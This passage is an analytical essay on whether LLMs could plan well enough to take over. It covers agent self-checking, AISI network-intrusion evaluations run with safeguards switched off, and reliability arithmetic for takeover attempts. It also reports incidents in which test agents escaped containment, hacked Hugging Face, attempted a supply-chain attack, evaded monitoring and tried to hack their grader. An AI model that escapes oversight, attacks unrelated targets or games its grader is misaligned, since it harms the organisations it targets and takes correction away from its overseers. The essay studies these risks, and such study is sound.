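Saba supports premise 5 by arguing that LLMs are "passive" and can't tell which parts of the text they take in are true. Saba also says that they only carry out multiplication and weighted addition, so it makes no sense to speak of their knowing anything.

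The complaint about text is fair, but it concerns a different ability from the one in premise 4, which requires only that E detect whether a particular change has happened. A reader who cannot tell which of two history books is right can still see whether a kettle has boiled. Even very simple machines can detect changes. A dishwasher cannot make plans or judge what is true, but it turns on its heater only after a sensor registers the right water level.

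The remark about arithmetic doesn't show that an LLM can't know whether a step has worked, because a chess program also does nothing but arithmetic and still responds correctly when it has won a rook. The word "passive" also no longer describes an LLM that runs as an agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy 1,200 photographs to a second drive and then delete the originals. Copying is g<sub>1</sub> and deleting is g<sub>2</sub>. The model writes the copy command, and the scaffolding returns a message that the command has finished. Before deleting anything, a careful agent writes a command to count the files on the second drive, which returns 1,187. With that number in its input, the model's most probable next output changes from the delete command to a request for a list of the missing files. The list shows 13 photographs whose file names aren't valid on the second drive. The agent renames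 and copies them, and a second count returns 1,200. It then compares checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, for each original and its copy. They all match, so it deletes the originals.

The agent needed a functional state that depended on whether the copying had worked and that changed what it did next, but it never had to judge whether its training text was true.

It did not need certainty either. Suppose that steps of some kind work 70 percent of the time, and that a check passes 95 percent of the steps that worked and 10 percent of those that failed. After a pass, the chance that the step worked is

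P(worked, given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 96%

A second check of the same quality, if its errors are independent of the first, raises this to about 99.5 percent. (Whether such odds are good enough for a plan with thousands of steps is a matter of reliability.)

An opponent can make the check useless by faking success. For example, a bank that suspects fraud might let a payment appear to go through while it calls the police. If the opponent can make failed steps pass the check 95 percent of the time, as often as successful ones do, then a pass is no evidence, and the chance that the step worked stays at 70 percent. Saba's argument would be much stronger if he restricted it to plans against people who control what the planner sees.

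### How often models guess

So an LLM agent can find out whether a step has worked. Whether it will bother to is a separate matter, and here the sceptics have some good evidence. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which tests both what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, uses the test to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate:

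Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55 percent, with both models at maximum effort. At Astra's rate, a model that knew the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions would answer about 236 of the other 400 wrongly and decline about 164. Only Claude Fable 5.2 recalled more facts than Astra, so a model can know a great deal and still often give wrong answers when it should decline.

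The rate measures caution, and a cautious system isn't necessarily capable. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0 percent. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The questions also test recall, whereas the agent with the photographs can count the files on the second drive instead of remembering how many there are. A model with a strong tendency to guess might still skip the count and report success. Researchers could measure this more directly by giving agents tasks in which some steps fail without an error message, and recording how often the agents notice.

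### A network with nobody defending it

A harder test of Saba's premise is a long task in which each step depends on earlier ones having worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for such tasks. The model has to get in, move through the network and reach a goal on its own.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI network called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Its designers had deliberately left a route for models to find. They left none in its successor, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. The results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

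| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. If the model's true success rate on this network were 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve only about 5 percent of the time.

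How the models succeeded matters more for Saba's argument. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. Running an experiment is a way of finding out what is true. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI also concluded the models could devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. That nearly describes E in premises 1 to 4. The model in the top row is the same GPT-6.2 Astra that guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer, yet it finished a long plan in a setting where it could test its guesses.

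The conditions were favourable, however. Thesis9 gives a full list of the limits:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users.
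- It had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding.

The absence of a security team matters most, because nobody was trying to deceive the models and a step that seemed to have worked usually had. The result therefore counts heavily against premise 5 as Saba states it, but much less against the restricted version about opponents who control what the planner sees. It also doesn't show that a model could avoid detection or keep its access once people were trying to remove it. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

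A completed run can also be misleading, because the model may have reached the goal in a way the testers did not intend. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But this does little to support Saba's argument, because a model that cheats successfully has still found something that works.

### LeCun's objection: foresight

Yann LeCun's objection is about what a planner can predict before a step, whereas Saba's argument is about what it learns afterwards. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called this "a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

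What they lack, in his view, is a world model, a system that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

A planner with such a model can apply f repeatedly. It considers an action from the present state, predicts the result, and then considers another action from there. It can then compare sequences of actions and carry out the one predicted to end nearest to its goal, without having tried any of them.

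Such foresight is valuable when a mistake is permanent. An agent that deletes the photographs and then discovers that the copies were corrupt gets accurate feedback, but too late to recover the photographs. Many steps in a bid for power would be like this, since people who noticed a failed attempt would be unlikely to allow another. The reply to Saba therefore does not answer LeCun's objection, which is a better argument than Saba's.

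Some of the experiments described earlier support LeCun. The models in Apple's puzzle study went wrong on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi after 40 or 50 moves, although the effect of each move was easy to predict. He can also point to V-JEPA 2, a different kind of system that plans with a learned world model. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, although the developers had collected no training data from those robots. This shows that LeCun's approach works for simple physical tasks, but it is not evidence that LLMs can't learn to do the same.

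There is evidence against him too. His claim in the lecture that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" is no longer accurate. By November, Artificial Analysis had a first version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The tasks were basic, but the leading models could do most of them, so the firm was already adding harder ones.

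The models that solved Zero Energy are a stronger counterexample in the digital world. To test a hypothesis about a network, an attacker has to expect one response if the hypothesis is right and another if it is wrong. Training on text may teach this kind of prediction fairly directly, because commands and their results are text. A model that has learned to continue a record of a computer session accurately has learned something close to LeCun's f for computers. AISI did not measure how often the models predicted responses correctly, and the models could have made up for poor predictions by making many attempts. Asking an agent to write down the result it expects before each command, and comparing this with the actual result, would help to show whether it succeeds through good predictions or many attempts.

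Few records exist of how a general staff or a frightened public reacts to an AI system's attempt to seize power. So LeCun may be right that LLMs, like human plotters, are bad at predicting such reactions, even if he is wrong that they are bad at predicting what computers will do.

His objection is also less reassuring than it seems. He told his audience that acting without foresight might be dangerous, and he does not think that machines in general will lack foresight. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build systems with world models. In an earlier talk quoted by Language Log, he said he wanted such systems to plan, reason and remember. He expects them to be "controllable and safe by design". If he succeeds, the claim that AI cannot plan will be false of these systems, and people's safety will depend on their design.

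### Agents that attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, agents acted against real organisations while their developers were testing them. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an internal test environment and reached the internet before the break-in. Salvaggio notes that similar reports about Anthropic and Meta followed. AISI described an incident of its own in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later identified the model as Claude Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

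Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* says that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI lost control of its models, the models hacked one of its partners, and the police became involved. It therefore calls it ridiculous to dismiss the break-in as a publicity stunt, as some people did.

A more serious reply is that the people in charge were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the break-in, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. One researcher told Scientific American that the test environment appeared neither well isolated nor well monitored, and another thought OpenAI should probably have cut it off from the outside world entirely. Salvaggio argues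 more generally that designers control the conditions under which a model may act, even though they do not control its every output.

The criticism of OpenAI is convincing, but it doesn't affect premise 5. Whoever was to blame, the agents went from one step to the next without a person telling them which steps had worked. The claim that the targets were easy doesn't affect the premise either. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that reaching some of the other accounts "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open", as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. This makes the agents look less skilful, but they still had to discover that the accounts were open and then use them, which according to Saba an LLM cannot do.

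GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, yet it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The other, unreleased model may have done most of the work. Still, a model that fails on a hardened test network may succeed against real targets, some of which are badly protected.

The incidents are weaker evidence about takeover itself, because breaking into a company is a small part of gaining power and much of it happened before anyone was resisting. When the staff made their decision on June 27, they had the alert in front of them and misjudged it. Defenders of the inability premise can say that people had a chance to stop the agents and would take it next time, but a system trying to gain power would benefit from the same kind of mistake.

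## How reliable a system must be

A sceptic can accept that LLMs reason and plan, and still argue that they make too many mistakes to complete a task as long as a takeover. A few impressive successes do not refute this argument, because an unreliable system also succeeds sometimes. Yann LeCun, who made the argument famous, acknowledges such successes. In *World Models*, the slides for his lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table.

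### How small errors add up

LeCun presented the reasoning in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, the probability that n steps all succeed is

P(all n steps succeed) = p<sup>n</sup>

A system with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right will get ten steps right in a row about 90 percent of the time, 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

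Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a system can finish with a chosen probability of success, s:

Longest task, in steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

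Sceptics can point to the top row, where a system that gets 99 percent of steps right still fails half of its 69-step tasks. Sinha and colleagues emphasise the difference between the rows. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, but it makes the longest task the system can finish half the time ten times as long.

LeCun applied the formula to tokens, but it has proved a poor fit for them. To get a 10,000-token answer right half the time, a model could make a fatal error on only about one token in 14,000. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they give a correct answer, so either their fatal errors are that rare or they recover from many of their mistakes. The formula is more useful for the steps of a plan, such as getting into a computer or persuading someone to send money.

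### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors are independent, fatal and never noticed.

Suppose a system does 99 out of 100 tasks perfectly and gets every step of the other one wrong. If each task has 100 steps, the system gets 99 percent of steps right and finishes 99 percent of its tasks. With the same accuracy per step but independent errors, it would finish only 37 percent. Dependence between errors can also make a system less reliable, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

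An error need not be fatal if the system can outvote it. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of steps right, tries each step three times and accepts the majority answer. It succeeds if all three tries are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

Checking can help even more. Suppose the same system checks each step, catches 95 percent of its errors and repeats the step whenever it catches one. In 1,000 tries, 900 are right, 95 are wrong and caught, and 5 are wrong and slip through. The system accepts only the 900 right ones and the 5 it missed, so 900 ÷ 905, or about 99.4 percent, of the steps it accepts are right. The differences are much larger over a long task:

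| Method | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| Majority of three tries | 97.2% | 6% |
| Catching 95% of errors and retrying | 99.4% | 57% |

Voting doesn't help if all three tries make the same mistake. Retrying works only if the failed try did no permanent damage. The example also assumes that the check never rejects a correct step.

### Keeping a running total

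Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate on a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

All but the smallest models did the first addition almost perfectly. Without a chain of thought, however, even the best of these open models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

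To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not fix it. It makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies.

Qwen's reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the models no longer saw their chains of thought from earlier turns.

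The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 9,750 additions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them.

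Sinha and colleagues conclude that when models fail on long puzzles, such as those in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, they may be failing to carry out a plan rather than failing to reason. Their experiment supports this, since the models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed. But the distinction does not help predict whether a takeover would succeed, because a badly executed plan fails too. The researchers acknowledge that their task is much simpler than real work and that they gave models no credit for correcting a mistake later.

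### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, chose a task on which a single mistake counts as failure. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making an error. They compare their approach to digital communication, in which bits get lost or flipped all the time but error correction lets engineers proceed as if this never happened.

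MAKER calls an LLM separately for each move and shows it only what it needs for that move. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, explains that discarding the history stops errors from accumulating in the text the model reads. MAKER also throws away badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too.

It then takes a vote. MAKER keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

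p<sup>k</sup> ÷ (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

For a model that gets 99 percent of moves right, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

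So a system made of fairly unreliable parts can be extremely reliable. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small, non-reasoning LLMs were good enough.

The vote has to take place at every step. A model that is 99 percent accurate per move would practically never complete a million moves without an error, so voting on complete solutions would be useless. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally in their experiment, where a single answer could depend on hundreds of additions.

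Voting also works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model chooses the right move 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move 60 percent of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its chance of getting the move right to about 16 percent, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

The Tower of Hanoi suits the method very well. Each position has a definite best move, the system always has the positions of the discs, and no one is working against it. People also decided in advance what counted as a step, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system might find the best way to divide up a task itself. A plan to win over an army doesn't come divided into a million small steps with known answers. MAKER is therefore a counterexample to the claim that errors must accumulate in any system built from LLMs, but it doesn't show that such a system could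 carry out an open-ended plan of the same length.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability on tasks closer to real work, most of them in software. Its standard measure, the time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do the tasks while METR times them. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

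In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher rates of success. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. LeCun's formula would predict a smaller drop, to about 44 minutes, if every minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

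METR has found that the 50 and 80 percent time horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If today's best models have the same ratio between the two as GPT-5 did, and the doubling continues, the 80 percent time horizon will reach 27 hours in about nine months. This estimate relies on an old model's ratio, but it illustrates why requiring more reliability may delay a capability without preventing it.

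METR's results also show why retrying may help less than the simple arithmetic implies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would succeed on 50 percent of first tries overall. Ten independent tries at that rate would almost guarantee success, but retrying can't raise GPT-5's success rate above about 67 percent because it always fails on a third of the tasks.

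The exact time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

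The difficulty added by each extra minute of human work also varies with the length of the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This is another reason not to treat a long task as a series of equally risky steps.

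### Reliability in ordinary work

The tasks behind METR's time horizons are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Seizing power would involve much messier work, and the sceptics have stronger evidence there. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

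AI companies see similar unevenness in their own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures on OpenAI's agents from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models).

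Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with the time horizons that METR's chart would lead people to expect. At 80 percent success, he estimates that the expected time horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. Part of the gap may arise because the expected figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. But there is other evidence that models fall short at real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee.

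These results are a good reason to doubt that today's models could run a long and varied project without help. They are weaker evidence about tasks in which an agent can fail repeatedly and keep going, such as breaking into AISI's undefended test network. An employer wants a report to be right when it arrives, but an intruder can keep trying passwords until one works.

### What a takeover attempt could survive

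Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that large real-world tasks may tolerate a few errors. A takeover attempt would survive some mistakes, such as a program that crashes and restarts, but not others, such as approaching a general who reports the plot.

Suppose a plan has thousands of steps that the system can check and repeat, and five where a mistake would ruin the plan. The chance of success depends almost entirely on those five. To have an even chance overall, the system has to succeed about 87 percent of the time on each of them. With fifty such steps, it would need about 98.6 percent. The n in LeCun's formula should therefore count only the steps where a mistake would ruin the plan, which may be far fewer than the total. Nobody knows how many such steps a takeover would involve.

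A whole attempt may also be repeatable. The following figures are illustrations and not estimates of any real risk. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that failure has no consequences. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

So a system that fails 99 times out of 100 would probably succeed in the end. But people may notice a failure and put a stop to the whole effort. If one failure in ten has this result, then each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 9.9 percent chance of ending everything. Whichever of these happens first decides the outcome, so the total chance of success is about

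1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

and further attempts beyond the hundredth would add almost nothing. The total is very sensitive to how often a failure ends the effort:

| Share of failures that end the effort | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Real attempts would not be independent. Copies of one model probably share its weaknesses, so 100 copies might all fail at the same point, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks. People would also learn from the failed attempts they noticed and fix their defenses, which would make each later attempt less likely to succeed. But a system that kept records could learn from its failures too.

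People can also notice a failure and not stop the attempt, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the test behind the Hugging Face break-in continue. A takeover might succeed despite even more mistakes if people hand over control voluntarily, because people often keep using systems they know are unreliable.

How reliable a system must be to take over therefore depends on the consequences of its failures. A system that could retry in private might succeed even with a low success rate, but one facing alert opponents would need to be right nearly every time on the steps it couldn't undo. The argument from unreliability is therefore strongest where people watch AI systems closely and act on what they see. In the illustration, if one in ten failures ends the effort instead of one in 100, the chance of success falls from 44 to 9 percent, even though the system is equally capable.

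## Power gained without reasoning

According to the necessity premise, nothing can take over the world unless it can reason logically. One clear case of something gaining lasting control over unwilling opponents without reasoning would refute this. A virus, a microbe, an ant and a computer program each come close in some respects.

### Four cases

The virus that causes covid-19 has a genome of about 30,000 chemical letters and no nervous system. Within months of the first reported cases, in December 2019, it had reached nearly every country. The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021. Most rich countries began vaccinating around December 2020, but a year later a variant called Omicron was spreading quickly even among the vaccinated. It had more than 30 changes in the protein that most of the vaccines targeted, and it soon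 displaced earlier variants almost everywhere.

The Great Oxidation Event began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from cyanobacteria started to build up in the air. These microbes live on sunlight and give off oxygen as waste. The air had previously held less than a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. The added oxygen changed the chemistry of the whole planet and probably killed many microbes that had no defence against it, though microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to count the losses. Others survived where oxygen doesn't reach, and their descendants still live in deep mud and in the guts of animals.

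The Argentine ant, which is less than three millimetres long, has spread from South America to every other continent except Antarctica, mostly in people's cargo. Neighbouring colonies fight in its home range, but in much of its new range, ants from distant nests treat each other as nestmates. In 2002, biologists described a supercolony that ran along 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to north-western Spain. These ants lose few workers to fights with each other, which helps them overwhelm native ants by numbers.

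On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. By a widely repeated estimate, it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy running. Morris foresaw that administrators could keep it out by faking a copy, so he made the worm stay anyway one time in seven. At that rate, a computer that the worm reached 70 times would collect about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed to a halt. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within about a day.

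| | Did it spread? | Did it displace others? | Did it overcome resistance? | Did it hold control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 virus | Yes, worldwide | Only older variants | Partly, through new variants | No |
| Oxygen from cyanobacteria | Yes, worldwide | Probably many microbes | It met no organised resistance | The change lasted, but nothing steered it |
| Argentine ant | Yes, on six continents | Many native ants | Yes, from other ants | Of territory, often for decades |
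| Morris worm | Yes, to about a tenth of the internet | No, though it crowded out other programs | Only what Morris had foreseen | No, most sites removed it within days |

The necessity premise is about reasoning by the system that takes over, so it can't be defended by pointing out that Morris reasoned when he planned the worm's attack. An LLM that could only recombine what it had read would be in a similar position to the worm, because people had already worked out many of the plans in its training text.

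### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished the intentional stance from the design stance, called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". A creature can do something effective without understanding why it works. A public radio discussion of an interview with Dennett (NHPR, 2017) connects the idea with Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin showed how blind selection can produce the appearance of purpose, and Turing offered evidence that a device with no insight can solve any problem precise enough to compute.

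Dennett compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí planned his church in advance. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes Dennett's remark that "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle". Each termite only responds to what is around it, for instance by adding mud where others have left some.

Selection can even produce a response to a countermeasure. Suppose that each case of an old strain of a virus infects three more people, while each case of a mutant infects only two, so the mutant stays rare. A vaccine then prevents 80 percent of the old strain's infections but only 25 percent of the mutant's:

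Old strain: 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 new infections per case

Mutant: 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 new infections per case

The old strain now declines and the mutant spreads. The ratio of mutant to old cases grows by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 in each round of infection. If there was one mutant case for every 10,000 old ones when vaccination began, the mutant will account for about half of all cases after ten rounds. The virus has adapted to the vaccine, although nothing in it represents the vaccine, not even a functional state like a chess program's.

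Adaptation of this sort has serious limits. The useful mutation has to arise by chance, and it gains its advantage only after people start using the vaccine. Unlike a general, who can prepare for an attack that nobody has tried, a virus cannot prepare for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Selection also requires a great many failures, in this case infections that are never passed on.

*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* points out a puzzle in Dennett's comparison. Dennett also believed that the human brain is more like a termite colony than people suppose. If so, Gaudí's foresight came from the combined activity of cells that foresee nothing. A system can comprehend things even if its parts can't, which counts against the common argument that LLMs lack comprehension because their parts lack it.

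### Why none of these was a takeover

Sceptics can fairly reply that none of these examples was a takeover. Saba excludes things like hurricanes from the start because they don't decide to do harm, but that exclusion is a matter of definition. Sceptics have a better reply if they look at what the virus, the ant and the worm gained.

The philosopher Adam Bales helps to make this precise. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

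- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do.
- **Incapacitation.** People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The pandemic incapacitated many people and, in a loose sense, made governments close schools and borders. But the governments chose those measures and later lifted them. The virus came nowhere near disenfranchising people, the effect that would be closest to takeover as defined here.

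Human reasoning has also beaten many unthinking opponents. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but a vaccination campaign had eradicated it by 1980. The Morris worm could not find new ways to spread once programmers had closed the security holes it used. These cases suggest narrowing the premise that taking over the world requires reasoning to the claim that a system has to reason to beat opponents who do.

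Reasoning gives people a great advantage in such contests, but it does not guarantee victory over something that cannot reason. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although scientists have known how it spreads since the 1890s and have many drugs and insecticides against it. The Argentine ant still occupies most of the territory it has gained. Researchers in New Zealand found that it had vanished from about 40 percent of the sites they surveyed, but apparently without much help from people.

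The covid-19 virus could adapt to countermeasures, but that was not enough to turn the disaster into a takeover. It could change the protein that a vaccine targeted, but it could not close the vaccine factory, bribe the regulator or persuade a parliament to cut the budget. It also could not direct what people did. Some parasites can direct their hosts in a narrow way. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, where the fungus can spread its spores. The fungus has power over the ant without any logic, but only for one purpose and only over the ants it is adapted to.

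To take over against opposition, a system would need to adapt and direct others in many kinds of situations, faster than its opponents could respond. Selection alone is unlikely to produce this ability, because it copies whatever succeeded in earlier trials, and a takeover can't be attempted thousands of times. A system that gets few trials has to predict the results of its actions before it acts. This requires something like reasoning in Harman's sense of revising one's beliefs, but not obviously the formal logic that most people are poor at. The system could also base some of its predictions on other people's attempts, since LLMs learn from texts that include the history of coups.

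### Worms that look for new ways in

The Morris worm of 1988 had a fixed set of attacks. An AI agent that fails to get into a computer can look for another flaw, as OpenAI's models did on the Zero Energy network. A worm built from such agents could get into some computers that a fixed set of attacks would not.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of this kind of risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader that would score their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by building a persistent botnet,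 a network of hijacked computers that the attacker controls. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improves.

The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. He gives no calculation for that period, and he presents the warning as a worry about what could happen, not as a forecast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial position is a reason to be careful about Amodei's proposals, but it does not make the warning about botnets false.

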